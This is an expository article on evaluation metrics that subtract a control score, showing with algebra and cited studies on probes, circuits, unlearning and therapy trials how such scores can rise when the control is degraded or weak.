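# Target-minus-control metrics that reward degrading the control

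## What a target-minus-control score is and how it can rise without a better target

A target-minus-control score is one measurement minus another. The target score, T, is the result on whatever the evaluation is about. The control score, C, is the result on a comparison task, model, dataset or procedure, and evaluators subtract it to discount anything that is not specific to the target. Medicine and psychology have long used such scores. Researchers now apply them to AI systems, for instance to judge which parts of a language model produce a given behaviour, or whether developers have really removed unwanted information from a model.

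People who use a target-minus-control score want it to rise when the target improves. But it also rises when the control gets worse or when someone picks a weaker control, and you can't tell from the score alone which of these happened.

### Why evaluators subtract a control

Patients who finish a course of psychotherapy for depression usually feel better than when they started, but some would have felt better anyway, because depression fluctuates and people tend to look for help when they are near their worst. *Placebo Effects in Psychotherapy* reports that in trials comparing a treatment, a placebo and no treatment, spontaneous variation accounts for about 35% of the treatment effect in depression. Many trials therefore put some patients on a waiting list and subtract their improvement from that of the treated patients. *Methods for pragmatic randomized clinical trials of pain therapies*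 explains that a waiting list controls for the natural course of the illness and for regression to the mean (extreme measurements tend to be followed by more ordinary ones), but not for placebo effects.

Therapy for depression looks more effective when it is compared with a waiting list than with usual care, probably because patients on waiting lists improve less. In *The overestimation of the effect sizes of psychotherapies for depression*, Cuijpers, Miguel and colleagues (2024) pooled 333 trials with 41,480 participants and sorted them by control group. Therapy beat waiting lists by 0.95 standard deviations and usual care, the help patients would ordinarily get, by 0.63. Patients in therapy improved by about the same amount in both sets of trials, 1.52 standard deviations in the waiting-list trials and 1.44 in the usual-care trials, a difference well within chance. Control patients improved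 by 0.37 on waiting lists and 0.64 in usual care. One explanation is that people on a waiting list put off changing anything until their treatment begins. After a correction for publication bias, the larger effect against waiting lists remained but the difference between the control groups did not, so this account is probable rather than settled.

Researchers subtract controls from measurements of AI models to remove effects they are not interested in. For example, a probe is a small model that learns to predict a property, such as a word's part of speech, from another model's internal activations (the numbers a network computes on the way to its output). A probe can succeed because the activations hold the information or because the probe has learned the task by itself. To account for the second possibility, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*,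 subtracted the probe's accuracy on a task with random labels from its accuracy on the real task, and called the difference selectivity. Researchers also use controls with ablations, which remove or replace part of a model's internal activity to see what changes. If an ability suffers, the part may serve that ability or the damage may be general. To tell which, researchers subtract the effect on an unrelated task and call the result specificity.

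A circuit is a subset of a model's components that researchers propose carries out one behaviour. Its faithfulness is how closely the circuit alone reproduces what the full model does. Researchers usually measure this with the logit difference, the model's raw score for the correct answer minus its raw score for a chosen wrong one. Unlearning means removing the effect of certain training data (the forget set) while preserving what the model knows from the rest (the retain set). *Storage Is Not Strategy* (Qian, Hong and colleagues, 2026) scores unlearning as the gain in forgetting minus the collateral damage, which is the drop in abilities the procedure should have left intact.

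### What a difference hides

The simplest target-minus-control score is the difference D = T − C, where T is the target score and C is the control score. The change in D equals the change in T minus the change in C, so lowering the control by one point raises D exactly as much as raising the target by one point, whatever the starting values of T and C.

| Version of the system | T | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|
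| Starting point | 80 | 50 | 30 |
| Target improves | 90 | 50 | 40 |
| Control worsens | 80 | 40 | 40 |
| Both worsen, the control more | 60 | 15 | 45 |

A developer who ranked the four versions by D would ship the one in the last row, which has the best score even though its target is the worst.

D also doesn't show the level of either score. On a scale from 0 to 100, a difference of 40 is compatible with any target from 40 to 100. When T and C are averages, differences on individual items can also cancel out. *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* (2026) examines attempts to bring the scores of models that saw test questions during training back to those of a model that didn't. The ideal gap between these scores is zero. If a fix pushes the scores on half of the questions too low and leaves the other half too high by the same amount, the average gap is zero even though the score on every question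 is still wrong.

Differences are also noisy. When two measures are highly correlated and vary by similar amounts, their difference is generally less reliable than either measure, as *The reliability paradox* explains for psychological tests. Subtraction removes the variation they share but keeps the measurement errors of both. Choosing the highest D out of fifty runs therefore partly selects for a control that happened to score low. *Piecewise latent growth modeling as the methodological standard for evaluation research* describes a related problem with before-and-after scores, where a positive difference can reflect a real change, regression to the mean or a chance alignment of errors, and the difference alone does not show which.

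Goodhart's law also applies when D is used to pick winners. Once people aim at a measure, it stops being a good measure, and *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) reviews many cases of this. People can increase a difference score by raising the target score or lowering the control score. Destroying an ability is usually easier than building one, so there is some reason to expect heavy optimisation of D to lower the control score.

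### Normalised scores

Many evaluations go one step further and divide the difference by the size of the gap that was there to close:

f = (c − b)/(m − b)

Here c is the result, b is the baseline, which serves as the control, and m is a reference that the result should reach. The score is 0 when the result equals the baseline and 1 when it equals the reference. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, define circuit faithfulness this way, with c as the circuit's logit difference, m as the full model's, and b as the logit difference that remains after ablating every component. *Can You Delete a Year of Market Data?* (2026) uses an unlearning score of the same type, which is 0 at the original model's loss and 1 at the loss of a model retrained without the deleted data.

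Normalising is useful because an ability that starts low will gain more raw points for the same effort. *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026) therefore reports the share of the headroom that training closes, which is the formula above with m set to 1. A success rate that rises from 20% to 60% has closed half of its headroom, and so has one that rises from 70% to 85%, although the raw gains are 40 points and 15.

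Dividing by the gap does not make the score safe from a bad baseline, however. Hold c and m fixed and let b vary. The quotient rule gives

df/db = [−(m − b) + (c − b)]/(m − b)² = (c − m)/(m − b)²

The derivative of the score with respect to the baseline has a squared denominator, so its sign depends only on c − m. When the result c is below the reference m, the derivative is negative, and a worse baseline raises the score. With m fixed at 3 and c at 2, the score is 0.50 for a baseline of 1, 0.75 for −1, and 0.90 for −7.

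The shortfall, 1 − f = (m − c)/(m − b), is the distance between the result and the reference divided by the gap between the baseline and the reference. In the example, the distance stays at 1 while the gap grows from 2 to 4 to 10, so the shortfall drops from 0.5 to 0.25 to 0.1. A bad enough baseline can make any fixed distance from the reference look negligible.

Unlike in a plain difference, equal changes in the result c and the baseline b don't affect f equally. A small increase in c raises f by that amount divided by (m − b), while an equal decrease in b raises f by only (1 − f) times as much. Lowering the baseline is therefore half as effective as raising the result when f = 0.50 and a tenth as effective when f = 0.90, so a degraded baseline helps the lowest scores most.

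A circuit sometimes scores above 1. One circuit in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) has a faithfulness of 3.48 because its logit difference is far larger than the full model's. For such a circuit the derivative is positive, so a worse baseline lowers the score towards 1. With m = 3 for the model and c = 5 for the circuit, baselines of 1, −1 and −7 give scores of 2.0, 1.5 and 1.2. If the aim is to match the model, and closeness is measured as distance from 1, a worse baseline still makes the circuit look better.

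Lowering the reference m also raises f, as long as the result beats the baseline. In the first example, with the baseline at 1, moving m from 3 to 2.5 raises the score from 0.50 to 0.67. A poor reference model inflates a method's score in much the same way as a poor baseline.

### Four routes to a higher score

The simplest way to raise D without a better target is to harm the control directly. If T stays the same and C drops, D rises by the size of the drop. This can happen unintentionally. *MC-EvoBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that learn from experience in the game Minecraft, includes a score that takes the result of an agent with relevant earlier experience and subtracts the average of two controls, one with unrelated experience and one with shuffled experience. On a test about species of wood, the agent with relevant experience scored the same as the agent with no experience on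 two of the three measures, but the adjusted score on both was +0.05. The controls must therefore have averaged 0.05 below the agent with no experience. With five runs per condition and confidence intervals that all include zero, the drop may well be noise, but a control that is low by chance raises D just as much as one that somebody has damaged.

A positive difference can come from a better target. *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (2026) compares copies of a model that had control over their rewards with copies that did not, and tests whether having control helped or lacking it did harm. The copies with control gained 3.81 points more than reference copies that did no reward learning. The copies without control gained 0.56 points more than the reference copies, with an interval from −0.22 to 1.50. Lacking control therefore did little or no harm, and the advantage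 came from the gain in the copies that had it.

The score can also rise when both the target and the control get worse, as long as the control gets worse by more. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Hard, Yet Reducible* for a score used to choose training images. The score measures how much brief training shrinks the gap between a model's loss on degraded images, such as foggy or dark ones, and its loss on clean versions of the same scenes. The clean images are the control, and loss measures error, so lower is better. Suppose training raises the degraded loss from 1.0 to 1.1 and the clean loss from 0.4 to 0.7. The gap shrinks from 0.6 to 0.4, which counts as an improvement under this score, although the model has got worse on both sets of images.

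In practice the damage was milder than that. When He and colleagues selected training data by this score, the final model did better in fog, rain and darkness than one trained without synthetic images (50.39 against 46.46 on a standard measure of image segmentation). It did slightly worse on clean images (67.41 against 67.84), where no other selection rule in their main comparison scored below 67.84. The loss of 0.43 is in the direction the algebra predicts, but it proves little on its own because each figure comes from a single run.

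General damage raises D only if the control loses more points than the target. If an intervention takes ten points off both scores, D does not change. If it cuts both by a tenth, D also shrinks by a tenth. Scores of 80 and 50, for example, fall to 72 and 45, and D drops from 30 to 27. The control will lose more when its task is more fragile than the target task, or when someone searches through many interventions and keeps those with the highest D.

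A control can be weak without anyone degrading it, as with the waiting list, and this is common in computing. In *AutoTuneBench* (2026), which concerns software that tunes other software for speed, one tuned program ran 10.6 times as fast as a naive starting file but 2.03 times as fast as the version the search had actually improved on. That version was already about five times as fast as the naive file, so the 10.6 figure includes a speed-up that did not come from the tuning. These scores are ratios rather than differences, but a weak control inflates both.

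Published papers often use weak baselines. *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (2026) compares the results that papers in one subfield report for the same methods. In 67.1% of the papers, at least one result was significantly worse than a value another paper had already recorded for that method. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) describes two audits by other teams. One team tried to replicate seven papers that credited reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) with better reasoning. It could not reproduce the improvements, because the papers had understated the untrained models' scores. The other team examined 76 papers in which machine learning appeared to solve partial differential equations faster than numerical methods, and found that 60 had underreported the numerical baselines. This can happen without bad faith, because researchers spend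 weeks tuning their own method and then run the competitor on its default settings.

In work on circuits, the corresponding decision is how to ablate. This choice sets the baseline b and also changes the circuit's own result c. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) reports that a published circuit that had scored 87% under its discoverers' procedure had a median score well over 100% under another reasonable procedure.

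The remaining way for the score to rise without a better target is for the control to start at or near its floor. A measure's floor is its lowest possible value, and many measures also have a highest value, or ceiling. Changes beyond these limits don't show. Accuracy cannot fall below 0%, and on a multiple-choice test it seldom falls far below the rate of guessing. Floors matter most for scores calculated from drops, such as specificity, which is the target's loss minus the control's loss. Suppose an ablation halves every ability a model has. A target at 90% falls to 45%, a loss of 45 points. If the control task starts at 80%, it loses 40 points, and the specificity is 5, which correctly reflects that the damage was indiscriminate. If the control task starts at 2%, it loses only one point, and the specificity of 44 makes the same ablation look highly selective.

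Some real control tasks start at the floor. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) tested GPT-2 small, an early language model, with arithmetic as the control and copying word sequences as the target. The model scored 0.0% on arithmetic and 99.5% on copying. No ablation could have lowered the arithmetic score, however much harm it did. The problem is less severe near the ceiling, where accuracy would still reveal a large loss, but a model can become much less confident in its answers without changing any of them. Huang therefore measured the probability that the model gave to the right answer, which can still change when accuracy is at the floor or near the ceiling.

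A score that subtracts the control's gain from the target's gain can mislead when the control starts at its ceiling. The control cannot improve, so training that helps with everything will appear to help only the target. With a plain D = T − C, damaging the control raises the score only until the control reaches its floor.

### When a lower control is a real improvement

A fall in the control can be a legitimate improvement, depending on the control's purpose. Some controls estimate a nuisance, something that contaminates the target score and that the evaluator wants to remove. Others serve only as a comparison for the target.

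Suppose the target score is T = S + N, where S is the thing of interest and N is the nuisance. If the control measures N accurately, the target-minus-control score D equals S. If N then falls while T stays the same, S must have grown, and the higher D is correct. But if damage to the control alone makes its score too low by h, then D = S + h, so D rises by h even though S has not changed. Interpreting a lower control therefore requires knowing whether N also fell in the target score.

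Hewitt and Liang's random-label task is the clearest case of a control that measures a nuisance, in this case how much a probe can memorise. Two of their probes had nearly the same accuracy on parts of speech, 97.2% and 97.3%, but their selectivities (target accuracy minus control accuracy) were 26.0 and 4.5. The first probe was simpler and had less capacity for memorising, so more of its success presumably came from the activations, and its low control score was a merit. Training that probe badly on the random labels would also have raised its selectivity, but would not have shown that it relied more on the activations.

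The waiting list is meant to provide a nuisance estimate of how much patients recover without therapy. If waiting itself reduces recovery by an amount h, that estimate is too low by h, and therapy's measured benefit is too high by the same amount.

All of this assumes that S and the nuisance add together without interacting. *The common factor of executive functions* points out that subtraction in reaction-time experiments rests on the same assumption, and that some psychologists reject it because mental processes interact. If the nuisance grows or shrinks with S, D does not measure S alone, even when the control has not been degraded.

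When the control is a comparator, a drop in the control score is a loss, whatever happens to the difference. A comparator measures performance worth keeping, such as how well a model tested in fog does on clean images, or the abilities an unlearned model should retain. It does not measure a nuisance that contaminates the target score.

In preference training, the margin is the score a model gives to a preferred answer minus the score it gives to a rejected one. Developers want the rejected answer to become less likely, so lowering the control is part of the aim, but they do not want the preferred answer to become less likely too.

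Sign conventions also differ between the families of scores. In ablation and unlearning, the score is the target's drop in performance minus the control's, so measurable harm to the control lowers it. A control that performs poorly from the start can raise the score, because its performance has little room to fall. For gaps between groups of people, evaluators want a small difference. If they treat the better-off group as the control, the gap narrows when that group's results get worse.

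| Family | Target | Control | Route that pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe selectivity | Accuracy on the real task | Accuracy on random labels | Harming the control directly, though a lower control can be legitimate |
| Ablation specificity | Loss on the target task | Loss on the control task | A control at its floor |
| Circuit faithfulness | Circuit's logit difference, relative to the full model's | Logit difference with everything ablated | A weak baseline |
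| Unlearning | Forgetting on the forget set | Collateral damage on the retain set | A control at or near its floor |
| Preference margins | Score of the preferred answer | Score of the rejected answer | Harming both, the rejected answer more |
| Group gaps | Result for the worse-off group | Result for the better-off group | Harming the control directly |
| Improvement and gap-recovered scores | Result after the new method | Result of the starting system or baseline | A weak control |

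## Probe selectivity and the random-label control task

A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on a real task minus its accuracy on a control task with random labels, so it rises when control accuracy falls. Control accuracy may fall because the probe is memorising less, which is what researchers want, or because something has made the random labels harder to learn without improving the probe.

### How the control task works

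Hewitt and Liang probed ELMo, a language model from 2018 that turns each word in a sentence into a vector (a list of numbers) that depends on the surrounding words. Their main task was tagging parts of speech in the Penn Treebank, a collection of English sentences that linguists labelled by hand with 45 tags. The control task keeps the sentences, the vectors and the tags, and changes which word gets which tag:

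1. Draw a random tag for each distinct word in the vocabulary. Common tags come up more often, so the mix resembles the real one.
2. Give every occurrence of the word that tag, whatever the sentence. If "run" draws "adjective", it is an adjective everywhere, in training and test sentences alike.
3. Train a probe on these labels, with the same design and settings as the probe for the real task.
4. Measure its accuracy on sentences held out of training, and subtract this from the accuracy of the real-task probe.

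A random tag is unrelated to grammar, so to predict it the probe has to identify the word from its vector and reproduce the tag paired with that word in training. Control accuracy therefore measures how well the probe can memorise.

Hewitt and Liang built a similar control for dependency edges, where the probe must identify the word that each word depends on grammatically (in "dogs chase cats", "cats" depends on "chase"). They randomly assigned each distinct word one of three rules: its target is always the word itself, the first word of the sentence, or the last.

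A high control score shows that a probe can memorise, but not that it did so on the real task. A probe that scores 97.3% on real tags and 92.8% on random ones may have gotten more than 4.5 points from the vectors. The real labels follow patterns that may be easier to learn than a list of words, and the probe may have used those patterns.

### Where the reported gains came from

Hewitt and Liang started from common default settings, such as 1,000 units in each hidden layer, and used the control tasks to pick better ones. For tagging, they shrank the hidden layers to 10 units and restricted the linear probe similarly. For dependency edges, they used a smaller hidden layer or a penalty on large weights. The table gives accuracies and selectivities before and after these changes. Occasional discrepancies of 0.1 are due to rounding.

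| Probe and task | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, tagging | 97.2 → 97.0 | 71.2 → 64.0 | 26.0 → 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, tagging | 97.3 → 97.2 | 92.8 → 80.6 | 4.5 → 16.6 |
| Two hidden layers, tagging | 97.3 → 97.2 | 93.2 → 81.7 | 4.2 → 15.4 |
| Bilinear, dependency edges | 89.0 → 91.0 | 82.4 → 83.1 | 6.6 → 7.9 |
| One hidden layer, dependency edges | 92.3 → 90.5 | 93.0 → 84.3 | −0.7 → 6.2 |
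| Two hidden layers, dependency edges | 93.9 → 92.8 | 92.0 → 89.8 | 1.9 → 3.0 |

The selectivity of the tagging probe with one hidden layer rose by 12.1 points. Its real accuracy fell by 0.1 and its control accuracy by 12.2, so the whole gain came from lower control accuracy. The linear probe's gain of 7.0 points also came entirely from the control, since its real accuracy fell by 0.2. On dependency edges, both probes with hidden layers lost accuracy on the real task and lost more on the control. Only the bilinear probe, the linear probe's counterpart for pairs of words, gained selectivity because its real accuracy improved.

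Selectivity can also fall when a probe improves. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, raised the two-layer dependency probe's accuracy on the real task from 93.9 to 94.7, the highest of any dependency probe in the comparison. It raised control accuracy more, from 92.0 to 93.5, so selectivity fell from 1.9 to 1.3.

The comparison of ELMo's layers follows the same pattern. A linear probe had an accuracy of 97.2 and a selectivity of 26.0 on the first layer, and 96.6 and 31.4 on the second. Subtracting selectivity from accuracy gives control accuracies of 71.2 and 65.2. Accuracy on the second layer was therefore 0.6 points lower for real tags and 6.0 points lower for random ones, which raised selectivity by 5.4 points.

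Hewitt and Liang reasonably suggest that a probe can identify words more easily from the first layer, which is closer to ELMo's raw word vectors, and may use their identities to predict tags. This, rather than a better representation of grammar, could explain why earlier researchers found higher tagging accuracy on the first layer. But a layer from which words are harder to identify would also get a higher selectivity, even if it held no more grammatical information. The pattern also reverses slightly for the bilinear probe on dependency edges, where selectivity was 6.2 on the second layer and 6.7 on the first.

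### Two readings of a lower control

The best argument for treating a lower control score as progress is that real accuracy can hold steady while memorisation falls. With 1,000 hidden units, the tagging probe scored 97.3%, but it had ample capacity to memorise, and the score didn't show whether it needed that capacity. With 10 units, it memorised far less and still scored 97.2%. The extra capacity evidently contributed almost nothing, so the vectors must make parts of speech easy to read. This conclusion depends on real accuracy having barely changed, which the difference score doesn't show.

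Hewitt and Liang chose settings to encourage both accuracy and selectivity, and their choice for the bilinear probe suggests that they did weigh both. Dropout had given that probe a selectivity of 16.7 and a real-task accuracy of 90.4. They instead picked a setting with a selectivity of 7.9 and an accuracy of 91.0, which they would have rejected if they had considered only selectivity.

The control task is more fragile than the real one by design, because the probe has to memorize a separate tag for every word instead of learning general patterns. Most restrictions on a probe will therefore reduce accuracy more on the control task, so selectivity can keep rising after real accuracy has begun to fall. Hewitt and Liang also tried training on about 10% and 1% of their 39,832 sentences. This worked for tagging, but it clearly reduced real accuracy on dependency edges. If a probe fails at the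 real task for lack of training, its results are little evidence about the model, whatever its selectivity.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object to maximising selectivity because it favours probes that are bad at memorising. They ask why anyone should penalise memorisation when people learn much of a language word by word. In their view, a probe estimates how much information the vectors hold about the tags, and the most accurate probe gives the best estimate.

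Pimentel and colleagues also dispute an example that Hewitt and Liang gave in favour of selective probes. The probe with a hidden layer often mistook singular names ending in -s, such as "Systems" in a company's name, for plurals. Hewitt and Liang suspected that the probe was combining cues in a way that misrepresented the model. Pimentel and colleagues reply that this probe was more accurate overall, so the errors are a reason to build better probes, not more selective ones.

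Which side is right depends on the question. Memorising does no harm if you want to know whether the information is there at all, but it matters if you want to know whether something simple can use that information, because a powerful probe may succeed even where a simple one would fail. Pimentel and colleagues call this second question ease of extraction. They accept that it is worth asking, but argue that nobody had yet defined it rigorously.

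### Words that never appeared in training

No probe can know the random tag of a word that was missing from its training data. Control accuracy therefore has a ceiling, which Hewitt and Liang give as the share of test words that also occur in training, plus chance accuracy on the rest. Pimentel and colleagues describe a "probe" with no learned parameters that reaches it. It is a lookup table that returns the tag a word had in training and, for unseen words, the most common tag. If u is the share of unseen words in the test set and g is the share of those words for which the most common tag happens to be right, its accuracy is

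(1 − u) + ug = 1 − u(1 − g)

The ceiling depends on how researchers split their data, so a different split can change selectivity even with the same probe. Suppose a probe gets 97% of real tags and 95% of random tags right on words it has seen. On unseen words, it gets 90% of real tags right, because context and word endings still help, but only 10% of random tags. The table shows its scores on two test sets.

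| | 2% of words unseen | 20% of words unseen |
|---|---|---|
| Real task | 96.9 | 95.6 |
| Control task | 93.3 | 78.0 |
| Selectivity | 3.6 | 17.6 |

Selectivity rises by 14 points, more than any gain Hewitt and Liang achieved by redesigning their probes, even though the probe is unchanged and its accuracy on the real task has dropped. Each extra percentage point of unseen words lowers control accuracy by 0.85 points and real-task accuracy by 0.07, so selectivity rises by 0.78.

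Probes that share a split have the same ceiling on control accuracy, so the ceiling is not a serious problem for comparisons between them. But when researchers cut the training data, more test words are unseen and the ceiling falls, which accounts for part of any gain in selectivity. An unseen word's random tag can't be learned from any number of examples of other words, though Hewitt and Liang took the gain as a sign that real tags need fewer examples than random ones.

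Comparisons between languages have the same weakness. Aduah and Meyer (2025), in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, used selectivity as their main tagging score for seven models and six languages, assigning one random tag to each distinct word. Selectivity was positive in every layer for every language except Igbo, and they attributed the exception to the scarcity of training data for Igbo's language family. That may well be right, because earlier researchers also found lower tagging accuracy in Igbo. But a language such as isiXhosa, which builds long words from many parts, will tend to have more unseen words in its test set and could get a higher selectivity for that reason alone.

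Comparing models within one language is safer, but not completely safe. When a model splits a word into several pieces, Aduah and Meyer give the probe only the first piece. A model that splits more words could make them harder to identify, which would lower control accuracy. AfroLM, one of the seven models, had the highest selectivity in four of the six languages, and they don't know exactly why. Splitting may contribute, but nobody has tested this. They print the real accuracies in an appendix, so readers can work out how much of a difference in selectivity came from the control.

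### A control that depends on the model

Hewitt and Liang argued that only the probe can learn a control task. If so, control accuracy should depend on the probe and hardly at all on the model being probed. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, tested this on GPT-2 small and a copy with random weights. They used three probes: logistic regression, a small neural network, and a prompting method that trains a prefix to make GPT-2 itself output the tag.

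| Probe | Real, trained GPT-2 | Control, trained GPT-2 | Selectivity, trained GPT-2 | Real, random weights | Control, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.28 | 74.48 | 19.80 | 13.14 | 7.66 |
| Neural network | 94.01 | 69.58 | 24.43 | 47.89 | 45.71 |
| Logistic regression | 89.56 | 48.75 | 40.81 | 38.84 | 35.76 |

On the trained model, logistic regression had the lowest real accuracy and by far the highest selectivity. It scored 4.45 points below the neural network on real tags and 20.83 points below it on random tags. Some of that gap may come from the layers each probe used rather than its capacity to memorise, because logistic regression used only GPT-2's last layer, while the neural network used a learned mixture of layers.

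All three control accuracies fell on the model with random weights, and the prompting probe's control accuracy fell from 74.48 to 7.66. Control accuracy therefore also depends on how easily a probe can extract word identities from the model. When selectivity differs between two models, or between two layers as in ELMo, the probe may have the same capacity to memorise in both.

Li and colleagues put more trust in the random model as a control. On that model, the prompting probe barely beat always guessing the most common tag (12.58%), which they take as a sign that the probe learns little by itself. But subtracting a random model's score is also a target-minus-control comparison and has the same weakness. The prompting probe works through GPT-2's own layers, and Li and colleagues suggest that random layers may stop it from working. Changing the control from random labels to random weights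 moves prompting from worst to best of the three probes.

### Control functions

Pimentel and colleagues propose a different control. They keep the real tags and strip information out of the vectors, using what they call a control function. They worked with BERT, another model whose word vectors depend on context, and replaced each vector with one that is the same for a given word in every sentence. Their score, the gain, measures what context adds:

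gain = H(Y | c(R)) − H(Y | R)

Here Y is the tag, R is BERT's vector and c(R) is the stripped vector. H is the uncertainty about the tag, in bits, that remains once you know the vector. A worse control leaves more uncertainty about the tag, which makes H(Y | c(R)) larger and the gain higher.

The true gain can't be negative, because processing a vector never adds information to it. But researchers have to estimate both terms with probes, and an imperfect probe overstates the uncertainty. If it does so by e<sub>c</sub> on the stripped vectors and by e<sub>r</sub> on the full ones, then

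estimated gain = true gain + e<sub>c</sub> − e<sub>r</sub>

A badly trained control probe raises the score. Pimentel and colleagues guard against this by training 50 probes for each estimate and keeping the one that does best on validation data, so the control probe is tuned as carefully as the target probe.

A weak choice of control function is harder to guard against. In tests on eleven languages, one control used fastText word vectors, which are learned from text and reflect spelling, and the other used one-hot vectors, which only identify the word. In Tamil, BERT left 0.58 bits of uncertainty about the tag, fastText left 0.47 and one-hot vectors left 1.57. BERT's gain, which is the control's remaining uncertainty minus BERT's, is therefore −0.11 bits against fastText and +0.99 against one-hot vectors, though BERT's own result is the same. The gain was positive in all eleven languages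 against one-hot vectors but in only five against fastText. Negative gains are impossible in theory, so the estimation errors must be large enough to matter.

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, argue that control tasks and control functions are equivalent. They measure selectivity with cross-entropy, the loss that probes minimise in training, instead of accuracy. The error in this measure has the same form as the one above, namely how badly the probe fits the control minus how badly it fits the target. They conclude that the two criteria differ only by irrelevant terms if the randomisation is perfect.

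Perfect randomisation here means that the random labels are independent of the vectors. Hewitt and Liang's labels don't meet this condition, because each word keeps the same label throughout and the vectors largely reveal the word. This is why their probes could score above 90% on random labels. The proof therefore doesn't cover the control task as they designed it.

The experiments don't show much agreement either. Zhu and Rudzicz ranked probes across more than 10,000 settings by selectivity and by gain. The rank correlations between the two criteria were 0.16 in English, 0.09 in French and 0.14 in Spanish, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The paper reported that the criteria "highly agree" and called the correlations comparable to strong baselines, but those baselines, which compare the accuracy and cross-entropy versions of a single criterion, were only 0.06 to 0.18. The two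 criteria did lead to similar rules of thumb, for example that a small penalty on large weights helps. But they rank individual probes very differently, as do the accuracy and cross-entropy versions of a single criterion.

### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how much effort it takes to reach a given accuracy. They count the bits needed to send the tags to somebody who already has the vectors. The better a probe predicts the tags, the fewer bits this takes, but the recipient also needs the probe, so the bits that describe it count too. The total is the description length, and lower is better.

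They calculate it in two ways. One charges directly for the probe's weights. The other, called the online code, sends the tags in blocks. After each block, both sides train a probe on everything sent so far and use it to encode the next block:

L = t<sub>1</sub> log<sub>2</sub> K − Σ log<sub>2</sub> p<sub>i</sub>(block i + 1)

K is the number of possible tags, and t<sub>1</sub> is the size of the first block, which is sent without a probe. The probe trained on the first i blocks assigns probability p<sub>i</sub> to the correct tags in the next block. The first block is 0.1% of the data, and the total sent roughly doubles at each step. If the vectors make a property easy to read, the probe predicts well after a few blocks and the code is short. Random labels take many more examples to learn, so their code is long.

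Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's tagging experiment with this measure. Layer 0 contains ELMo's word vectors before they include any context. The code lengths are for the online code, in thousands of bits.

| ELMo layer | Real accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity | Real code | Control code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 | 96.3 | −2.6 | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 5.6 | 96 | 515 |
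| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 7.9 | 115 | 717 |

On layer 0, the probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones, but the random tags needed a code almost twice as long. Code length also gave more stable results than accuracy. Across ten probe designs on this layer, the code was shorter for the real tags in all ten, while accuracy was higher on the random tags in eight.

The biggest advantage of description length is that you can interpret the real task's code length by itself. Poor training makes that code longer, which worsens the score. Using the real code alone also changes the ranking of the layers: the code is shortest on layer 1, whereas selectivity is highest on layer 2. Subtracting the real code from the control code puts layer 2 ahead again, by 602 to 419, because its control code is so long. Replacing accuracy with a better measure therefore doesn't help if researchers keep subtracting.

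Description length still depends on the probe's type and training, and the two ways of calculating it sometimes give conflicting results. For coreference (deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing), Voita and Titov compared ELMo's second layer with a version whose upper layers had random weights. The code that includes the probe's weights was slightly shorter for the random version (54.3 against 56.8), while the online code was clearly shorter for the trained one (55 against 65).

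### Labels that no probe can learn

Control tasks remain standard advice. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a large survey of interpretability research, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recommend reporting control-task baselines and suggest description length as a further check. They also write that high selectivity indicates that a representation genuinely encodes the property. This claim is too strong, because selectivity can also be high when the probe is less accurate or the layer makes word identities hard to recover.

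The survey describes a control task as one that assigns random labels to inputs, which covers two different designs. Hewitt and Liang give each word a fixed random label, so a probe can learn which label goes with which word. Other researchers shuffle the labels between examples, which removes any pattern the probe could learn.

*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) studies models that track a running state through a sequence, such as whether the number of 1s so far is odd (parity), how deeply brackets are nested, or the combined result of a series of permutations. For the control, Jiang shuffled the labels between sequences, keeping each sequence's series of labels intact, and trained probes of the same capacity as the real ones on the shuffled labels. Jiang used ten shuffles and three training runs of each model. The baseline is the accuracy a probe could reach from the position in the sequence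 alone.

| Task | Baseline | Range of average control accuracy | Real accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 50.00% | 49.80–50.20% | 99.97–100% |
| Bracket depth | 24.23% | 24.15–24.32% | 100% |
| Permutations | 17.71% | 17.47–17.88% | Near 100%, except 93.83% for one type of model |

Control accuracy barely varies, so selectivity is accuracy minus a constant, which is 50 points for parity. Within each task, selectivity therefore ranks probes and layers in the same order as accuracy. Nobody can inflate it by degrading the control, because control accuracy is already at its floor.

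But this control can't distinguish a probe that works out the parity itself from one that reads the answer from the model, which is what Hewitt and Liang designed theirs to do. Shuffled labels have no link to the sequences they are attached to, so no probe, however large, can predict them on new sequences, and both probes would get the same flat control score. The control is still useful for checking the experiment, because a score above the baseline would mean that test data had leaked into training or that something else was revealing the labels.

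To test whether a probe relies on an easy cue, researchers need a control that has the cue. Jiang built one for a related task, predicting which of two types the innermost open bracket was. The control, a probe given only how often each symbol had occurred, got 75.5% right. Jiang then built a test set in which those counts carried no information about the answer, so a probe using only them would score exactly 50%. On that set, a probe on the third of four layers of a transformer trained for this task averaged 96.1%, with a fairly wide spread between training runs. The control's score fell because Jiang had removed the cue from the test items, which meant the real probe couldn't use it either.

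## Ablation specificity and controls that cannot fall

A probe can show that a model's activations hold some information, but not that the model uses it. To find out, researchers ablate part of the model and calculate the specificity of the damage:

specificity = (target before − target after) − (control before − control after)

Specificity is high when the control loses little, either because the ablation spared it or because it had nothing to lose.

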